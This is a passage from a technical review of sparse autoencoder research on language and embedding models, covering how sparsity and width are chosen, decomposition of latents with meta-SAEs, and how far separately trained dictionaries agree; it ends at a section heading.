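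They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. K-sparse probes also did best at around that value across more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

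The first-letter experiments at the same layer give this some independent support, since the main letter latents were better detectors at an L0 of 160 than at 40 or 640. But the estimate of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of one small model, and the right value could differ in other layers or models. The angle measure also works best if the true features are nearly perpendicular. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that strong correlations in language-model activations lead to dictionaries whose directions are far from perpendicular. If so, the dictionary with the lowest similarity between directions may not be the true one.

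Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. In one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0. There may be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma appeared cleaner than at 200 while others appeared more mixed, perhaps because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents and some features need a lower threshold than others.

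### Why better reconstruction can mean a worse dictionary

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lower curve. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* identifies two assumptions behind this practice: that better reconstruction at the same L0 means a better SAE, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as another. The 50-feature data contradict both. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error than the true dictionary, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents bore almost no relation to the true features. A training method that found a model's real features would therefore look worse if researchers tested it only at low L0.

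Correlation makes the plots even less reliable. In larger synthetic experiments, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that stronger correlations between features improved explained variance while making the latents slightly worse detectors. At the correct L0, the true dictionary in the toy data also reconstructs best, so a lower error does not always come from a worse dictionary. But without knowing the correct L0, a reader of the plot cannot tell whether an improvement comes from better features or from more mixing.

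Recent papers still compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. *AdaptiveK* (2025) claims to outperform other SAEs partly on the basis of lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates SAEs for the Qwen3 models at L0 values of 80 and 160, using sparsity-reconstruction curves and a measure of how much the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. The second measure tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to make predictions, but a dictionary that mixes correlated features could do well on it too.

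### Wrong settings or a wrong objective?

A defender of SAEs could accept all of these results and argue that better choices of width and sparsity would fix hedging without a new objective. In the toy data, ordinary training recovered every correlated feature when the SAE had enough latents and the right L0. Combination latents and absorption are harder to blame on the settings, because they can appear in an SAE that has a latent for every feature.

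The settings may not have to be exact. For the data with about five active features, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports a run that summed two reconstruction losses, one at an L0 of 4 and one at an L0 of 8, with 20 times as much weight on the second. The SAE recovered all the features, although neither L0 was correct. But adding a second loss changes the objective, and the weight of 20 came from trying values on data whose features were known.

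The data in the successful runs also had correlated features but no strict hierarchies, which real data probably contain and which make recovery harder. In the 20-feature data, the strengths of the features were varied specifically to prevent absorption. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) argues that the objective itself can favour merged and split features, even without any limits from the encoder, the optimiser or the amount of data.

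The main reply to the defence is that nobody knows the right settings. *SynthSAEBench* lists the number of features in a language model and the strength of their correlations among the properties that researchers do not know how to set in synthetic data. Training at many L0 values can narrow down the sparsity for a given width, but it takes a lot of compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on toy data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

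Having too few latents is harder to fix than having the wrong sparsity. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what an SAE should do if a model has an almost endless number of features, each rarer than the last. The reply was that a correct L0 could still exist, because only a limited number of features would be active on any one input, but an SAE would have to be almost infinitely wide to capture them all.

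The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the other 25 features.

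## "Einstein" taken apart: are the latents of any dictionary the basic units?

The toy data in the previous section had a correct dictionary width, but a language model may not have one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wide enough SAE would find the model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its units can be broken into smaller ones). A dictionary with latents for red, blue and triangle but not for square could be atomic but incomplete. If it instead had one latent for every coloured shape, it could be complete but would not be atomic, because each latent could be split into a colour and a shape.

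### Moving latents between dictionaries

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, which adds the contribution of a latent from one SAE to the output of another. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is an offset plus the sum of its latents' contributions. Suppose an input contains two perpendicular features, A and B, each of strength 1, and a narrow SAE has a latent only for A. Its squared error is 1. Adding a wider SAE's latent for B reduces the error to 0. Adding the wider SAE's latent for A instead counts A twice and raises the error to 2.

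The researchers trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted the wider SAE's latents by similarity. If a latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every column in the narrower SAE, they classed it as novel. They classed the rest as reconstruction latents, which mostly restate what the narrower SAE already has. An earlier account of the work, *stitching saes of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each latent of the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768:

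| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest columns in the narrower SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

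The researchers swapped the reconstruction latents instead of adding them. They linked latents from the two SAEs whose columns had a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. Some groups contained one latent from the narrower SAE and the several latents it had split into. Others contained several latents from the narrower SAE and one from the wider SAE, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined them. The researchers added the novel latents and then swapped the groups, gradually turning the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one. They continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents.

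Swaps almost always lowered L0, so the wider SAE described the same information with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues report that swaps generally raised the error but lowered it on average over the whole sequence, which is possible if a few swaps brought large improvements. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

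The sorting is only approximate. A column that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel. A lower error doesn't prove that a latent is new either. The L1 penalty makes reconstructions too small, so a latent that repeats something already in the dictionary can lower the error by making up the shortfall. This may be why 281 reconstruction latents lowered the error. Still, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered it, which is hard to explain unless most of them added something that was missing.

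The narrower SAEs were therefore incomplete. A wider SAE could still be complete, and the error was still falling between the two widest, from 1.21 to 1.14. Canonical units could also exist even if narrow SAEs miss most of them. If GPT-2 had a million, an SAE with 768 latents would miss nearly all of them. The swapped latents are a stronger challenge to canonical units, because a wider SAE that only added missing units would not need to replace the ones already found. Changing the width also made more difference than retraining at the same width. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a match.

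### An autoencoder trained on a decoder

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each column from a small number of more general directions. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with an average of four active per column.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

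Overall, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder columns. If these 768-entry columns were random, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a typical column, so the latents share much of their structure. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4o-mini match descriptions of a latent's parts to the right latent out of five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the parts are related to the whole, but the four wrong options were random latents, so a list of loosely associated topics could have done well too.

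The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that a wide SAE's latents are largely combinations of a narrow SAE's latents. If so, the meta-latents are no more trustworthy than a narrow SAE's latents, and Chanin and colleagues, studying other models, found the most hedging in narrow SAEs.

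### Which is the part and which is the whole?

A meta-SAE has the same kind of objective as the SAE it decomposes, so it could also combine, split or absorb whatever the real parts are. The researchers also chose its width and set the average number of parts at four. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could have had a separate meta-latent for every column, and every latent would then have appeared atomic.

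Decomposition can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose that four specific latents each combine a general direction $g$ with a direction of their own, in equal amounts and all at right angles. Adding their columns gives a vector that contains $g$ four times and each of the other directions once. Its cosine similarity with $g$ is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4}} \approx 0.89$$

Four specific latents can therefore reproduce 80% of the general latent's squared length. One could build "German scientist" from latents for four German scientists, just as a meta-SAE builds individual scientists from "German" and "scientist". The general direction suits a small dictionary better because many columns can reuse it, but whether this efficiency identifies the model's own units is the point in dispute.

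Peng and colleagues interpret their dictionaries the other way round, describing the latents of narrower SAEs as mixtures of the latents in their widest SAE, which again stand in for the true features. In their SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on the word "transform" but also on questions about the robots of the Transformers franchise. They decomposed it into latents from the widest SAE for the word, the franchise, electrical transformers, sequences of geometric transformations and the idea of change. Here the narrow SAE combines the wide SAE's simpler units. The decomposition cannot confirm that the widest SAE's latents are basic, because Peng and colleagues assumed that they were, but it is as easy to interpret as the one for Einstein.

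Peng and colleagues' explanation for missing general latents, that the SAE may activate too few latents at once, could also apply to "Einstein". Widening an SAE does not remove this limit unless L0 rises too, and in Leask and colleagues' SAEs, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the width rose from 3,072 to 98,304. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, latents for different word beginnings had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 at a width of about 32,000 and 0.008 at about 131,000, but the wider SAE could also activate more latents at once, as in their prefix experiment. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries of equal width but different L0 would separate the effect of L0 from that of width. If Peng and colleagues are right, the variance the meta-SAEs explain should fall as L0 approaches the correct value.

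Both sides could be partly right. Einstein was German, a scientist and famous, so a latent for Einstein can absorb those general directions, as "short" absorbed "starts with S". The latent would then be impure, but the model could still have a feature for Einstein. That feature would be in the part of the column that the meta-SAE doesn't reconstruct, which is 45% of the variance for the average latent. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a model that associates relativity with Einstein and not with Planck must distinguish them somehow.

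Stitching supports this interpretation. In an earlier comparison by the same group, the closest match to "Einstein" in the SAE with 3,072 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.39. "Einstein" would count as novel by the stitching threshold, although the meta-SAE decomposes it into things the narrower SAE already had.

### Does the model use the parts or the whole?

Decomposing a direction does not show how the model uses it. The model could read "German" and "scientist" separately from the activations, use the complete direction to retrieve facts about Einstein, or do both. Only an experiment on the model can show which it does.

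Leask, Bussmann and their collaborators ran an experiment on GPT-2's knowledge of cities in 2024. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model favoured France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. When they instead removed three of the meta-latents inside the Tokyo latent and added one for Romance-language words, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Asia and, by a small margin, in Japan.

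The parts can therefore have separate effects, which an indivisible Tokyo latent would not allow. But the researchers found this edit by trying every combination of meta-latents, they tested only a few cities, and they could not change every combination of attributes. One meta-latent that could move Tokyo to France represented "-us" in words, which has no obvious connection to the country. The experiment also does not show whether GPT-2 uses the whole Tokyo direction in addition to its parts. Removing only the portion of a latent that the meta-SAE cannot explain would test this more directly. If the model then lost facts specific to Tokyo or Einstein, it would be using more than the shared parts.

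### Dictionaries that are harder to take apart

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later trained meta-SAEs on the decoder columns of two types of SAE to measure how much structure the latents share. At a width of 36,864, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK SAE's decoder columns and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. Both SAEs had been trained on the same language model with about the same number of active latents, so the difference must come from how they were trained. At least some of the shared structure is therefore not a fixed property of the model's features.

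*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains an SAE so that its latents resist decomposition. It trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and adds a penalty to the main SAE's loss for every decoder column that the meta-SAE can reconstruct well. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. A language model's score for the accuracy of the latents' descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

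These gains are small, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. With the strongest penalty, the correlation between latents increased instead. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when they share real structure. The examples also differ from "Einstein" because they split a latent into more specific ones, whereas taking "Einstein" apart should leave more general ones. For instance, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Levinson accepts that a separate latent for "Einstein" may be justified.

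A clearer definition of a basic unit would help only if it were based on the right property. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines atoms as nearly perpendicular directions and holds that any representation can be expressed with a few of them. By that definition, "Einstein" and "scientist" could not both be atoms if their directions were similar, even if the model used both. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends one latent per concept and argues that too few latents leave concepts missing or mixed, while too many produce unused latents or duplicates. This assumes there is an ideal number of concepts, but Leask and colleagues doubt that one number suits every purpose.

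### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that canonical units exist. They recommend that researchers either look for them with other methods or accept that SAEs offer different levels of detail. Researchers who take the second option would try several widths and keep the one that works best for their task. "Einstein" might be the right unit for finding text about Einstein, and "German" for changing what a model says about nationality.

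Their own comparisons did not favour a particular width. They measured how well the single best latent predicted the label on eight classification datasets, and the effect of width varied by dataset. They also used Targeted Probe Perturbation, which switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Wider SAEs generally scored lower, though not at every step. Chanin later audited SAE benchmarks and concluded that researchers should not use this test to evaluate SAEs, so the downward trend is weak evidence for choosing a narrow SAE.

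Another option is to combine widths. *stitching saes of different sizes* describes "Frankenstein" SAEs, built by collecting the novel latents from a series of SAEs and retraining their decoder columns. One with 40,214 latents had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, these SAEs activate far more latents at once, which accounts for part of the improvement in reconstruction. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE.

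## Do separately trained dictionaries agree? Seeds, data and sizes

If an SAE recovers features that exist independently of it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features, even if they start from different random weights. Early results suggested that they do. Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement.

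### Pairing the latents of two runs

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so the latent for Arabic script might be number 5 in one run and number 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two runs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

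Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the sixth feedforward layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, had only 42% of their latents in common, even though both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Most latents had either a close match or no real equivalent.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia to test whether more runs would eventually find every latent. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

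Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent scored 0.87 out of 1 at telling which passages activate it. The closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would have had no sign that the legal latent was missing.

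Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, where training can stop. Agreement rose with longer training but fell when they widened the SAE or let more latents fire. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

### The type of SAE matters

Part of the gap between 94% and 42% comes from the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

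Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE types at the same width:

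| SAE type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 autoencoder was the most reproducible and the worst at reconstruction. JumpReLU nearly matched TopK's reconstruction with about a third as many unstable latents, so separately trained dictionaries can agree more without reconstructing much worse.

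Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Position*. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, which they measure by the average similarity of paired decoder directions. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80, while L1 autoencoders scored lower, partly because more of their latents almost never fired. Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest agreement for each SAE type, so the 0.80 reflects careful tuning rather than a typical run. Together, the three studies suggest the ranking depends on the model, the layer and the tuning.

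### What the runs disagree about

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words more often and phrases less often. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

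The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space. The main directions of that part in one run also described the unstable latents of another run well. The SAEs therefore learned different directions within much the same region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 ground-truth features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Runs can therefore disagree about features that do exist, when the SAEs cannot separate them. It is still unknown whether most unstable latents in GPT-2 arise this way.

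The encoder is another source of disagreement. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single-step encoder with a procedure that searches for the best latent activations for each input. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between the resulting dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE.

The loss itself may also favour some directions that do not reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But the training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not only a result of poor initialisation.

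### More data helps, up to a point

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much training data an SAE needs before its latents settle. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

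| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, although the BatchTopK autoencoder shared almost none of its latents with the reference. This is direct evidence from a language model that good reconstruction does not determine which dictionary an SAE learns.

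The dictionaries were still related, however. For 67% of the latents in the 5-million-token BatchTopK autoencoder, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner in the reference. The average decoder similarity was 0.45, so many latents had a recognisable counterpart that pointed in a rather different direction.

Even these figures may overstate the agreement between SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the paired latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

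Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data should make two dictionaries converge under certain conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, and their samples must be large enough to represent the average loss accurately. Training must then find the lowest loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, may have that loss. More data directly improves only the accuracy of the samples and cannot make the best dictionary unique. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% as training increased to 10 billion tokens.

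### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that separate SAEs do converge on real features. They start from a postulate, which is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = Az(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

The columns $a_i$ of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atomic features, or atoms, and each has length one. The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

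$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma\,\lVert v \rVert_2$$

Two different lists of $K$ strengths differ in at most $2K$ places, so this condition ensures that they never produce the same representation.

Now suppose that a different dictionary, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active at once, also reproduces every representation exactly and meets the same condition. Peng and colleagues prove that $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$, and that a dictionary with both $m = M$ and $k = K$ must be $A$ with its columns reordered. They also prove that

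$$m < M \;\Rightarrow\; k \ge 2K$$

If a model had a million atoms and used up to 30 at a time, an exact dictionary with fewer than a million directions would need at least 60 of them on some inputs. In this sense, the atoms are the only efficient dictionary.

The theorem assumes that every set of $K$ atoms can occur together, at widely varying strengths. Strict hierarchies violate this assumption, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The theorem also concerns the largest number of latents active on any input, whereas an L1 penalty or BatchTopK favours a low average. In a dictionary wider than $A$, an extra latent for a common combination can lower the average without changing the maximum. The theorem's uniqueness result therefore doesn't rule out combination latents that lower the training loss.

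Real SAEs are also too narrow to hold every atom and never reconstruct perfectly. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. Consider a dictionary with $m < M$ directions and at most $K$ active, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It recovers the direction and the activations of every atom for which

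$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the total frequency of the atoms outside the $m$ most common. The constant $C$ depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms meet the condition. A wider SAE should therefore recover the atoms that a narrower one found, along with rarer ones.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose $K$ is 2 and red occurs with triangle on some inputs and with circle on others. To reconstruct both kinds of input well, the dictionary needs one pair of latents that spans the red-triangle plane and another that spans the red-circle plane. Four latents in the three-dimensional space spanned by these planes would violate the distinctness condition, so the two pairs must share a latent. That latent must point along red, because the planes meet only there.

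This works only if no atom almost always appears with another, the strengths vary freely, and the researcher allows the right number of active latents. A third theorem shows that activations can also be recovered for parents and children, provided that a child can be stronger than its parent. The guarantee is also weak, because if frequencies fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, and the constant in the proof is extremely large. Peng and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, and their SAEs recovered far more atoms in simulations.

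### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow SAE will reappear in every wider one. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and from Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents were persistent. When they compared activations instead of decoder directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

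They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed:

| Width | Gemini: matched in every wider SAE | Nemotron: matched in every wider SAE | Gemini: matched at the same width with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The SAE with a width of 512 is highly reproducible, but many of its latents do not reappear in wider dictionaries. These latents may be combinations that a small dictionary reliably learns and a larger one replaces. At a width of 32,768, almost as many latents disappear when the seed changes as when the width increases, so much of the apparent effect of width may come from randomness in training.

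Peng and colleagues found that persistent latents were usually more common than others, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, the persistent latent was the more common one in 80% to 92% of pairs.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

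The mixtures were less different than they may seem, because eight of the ten possible pairs shared some datasets. The baseline had the same overlap, so overlap alone does not explain why the SAEs did better. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate two components when the data vary almost equally along both.

### How a lost general feature returns

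Peng and colleagues' general latent for words beginning with "a" faded at middle widths and returned at larger ones. They explain this U-shape with molecules, which are latents that mix several atoms. Take three atoms at right angles, "pet", "cat" and "dog", and inputs that contain "pet" together with either "cat" or "dog", all at strength 1:

| Latents for the family | Directions learned, before scaling | Squared error | Active latents per input | Does one latent fire on every pet? |
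|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 0 | 2 | Yes |

With one latent, the SAE blurs cats and dogs together. With two, it has one for cats and one for dogs, but none that fires on all pets. With three, it can represent the atoms "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. The third latent helps only if the atoms' strengths vary, as when a strong "pet" occurs with a weak "cat". If the strengths were always 1, two latents would already give a perfect reconstruction.

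The sparsity limit matters as much as the width. If only one latent may fire on each input, "pet" and "cat" cannot both be active, so the mixed latents remain the better choice in a dictionary of any size. Raising the limit to two means that even a dictionary of two latents can keep a general one. One latent could point along pet + dog and the other along cat − dog. A dog would activate only the first, a cat would activate both, and both reconstructions would be exact.

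The U-shape vanished when Peng and colleagues set the limit to 128 throughout. But they retrained only the SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, not the one with 2,048, where the general latent had lost most of its family. They suspect that too strong a sparsity penalty also explains the cluster of San Francisco latents in Anthropic's large SAEs. If so, each of those latents would contain a shared direction for the region.

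Raising the limit can preserve a general latent but make the dictionary as a whole less persistent. At a width of 4,096, the share of latents that persisted in every wider SAE fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

### How far the results conflict

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover a growing number of stable features. Both descriptions can fit the same data, because wider dictionaries have more matching latents in total but also many more that don't match. Between two Gemini SAEs that differed only in seed, the share of matching latents fell from 92% at a width of 512 to 54% at 32,768, while the number of matches rose from 470 to 17,856.

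How often latents fire helps explain this. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Most of the latents that a wider SAE adds fire rarely, so its average agreement falls even if the common ones remain stable. But frequency is only part of the explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched latents that fired often.

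The studies also measure agreement differently. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and the decoder to match, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions in their main test. At a width of 32,768, agreement was 42% for Pythia and 54% for Gemini, which is not a large gap given the difference in method.

A threshold of 0.7 can also count an impure latent as a match. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, the column for words beginning with "ab" contained about 0.85 of the widest SAE's "ab" direction and 0.36 of its general "a" direction. Its similarity to the "ab" latent would be roughly 0.85, even though it had absorbed part of the parent. Persistence at this threshold therefore does not show that an SAE has found a pure atom. The threshold is still informative. When Song and colleagues asked a language model to compare descriptions of paired latents on a scale from 1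 to 10, pairs with similarities above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

The largest remaining difference is the kind of model. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole passage, while the other studies used the activations at each token inside a language model. Those activations also carry information that the model needs only for its next computation, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on them. Gerasimov and colleagues' average of 75% on GPT-2 suggests that substantial agreement is possible inside a language model, but they compared only SAEs of the same width, so the figure does not show whether latents persist as the SAE grows.

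### When runs agree on the wrong answer

Researchers cannot measure how well an autoencoder recovers the true features of a real model, so Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a stand-in. In synthetic data with 80 features, TopK autoencoders with 160 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because different runs used their spare latents differently. With 800 features and only 80 latents, the similarities were 0.75 and 0.60. Agreement understated recovery in both cases, so they treat it as a practical lower bound.

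That bound depends on the data. The features in these tests were equally common and had no hierarchy, so the loss did little to push separate runs towards the same mistake. Absorption can lead them to the same mistake. If two runs both learn a child latent that points along the sum of the parent and the child, they agree perfectly, but the latent has a similarity of only 0.71 to the child's true direction. The SAEs trained on two colours and two shapes likewise learned the same diagonals at almost every setting, although the independent factors lay along the axes.

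Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Agreement between those SAEs, even ones trained on different layers, may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the training text and the SAE method alone could produce the agreement between SAEs. When they trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost all of the stable latents disappeared. The agreement must therefore depend on structure that GPT-2 learned, although the recurring latents could still be repeatable mixtures of features.

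*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs of latents have similar effects on a model's output, as well as how many have similar decoder directions. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs with similar effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Similar effects show that two latents are interchangeable for a particular edit, but two latents that had absorbed the same parent feature could also have similar effects.

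## Synthetic data with a known answer

Separate runs can agree on the same wrong feature, so the learned features still need to be compared with the true ones, which is possible only with synthetic data. SAE training violates most of the conditions of the theorems about recovering sparse features, so those theorems support SAEs less than they seem to.

### What the recovery theorems promise

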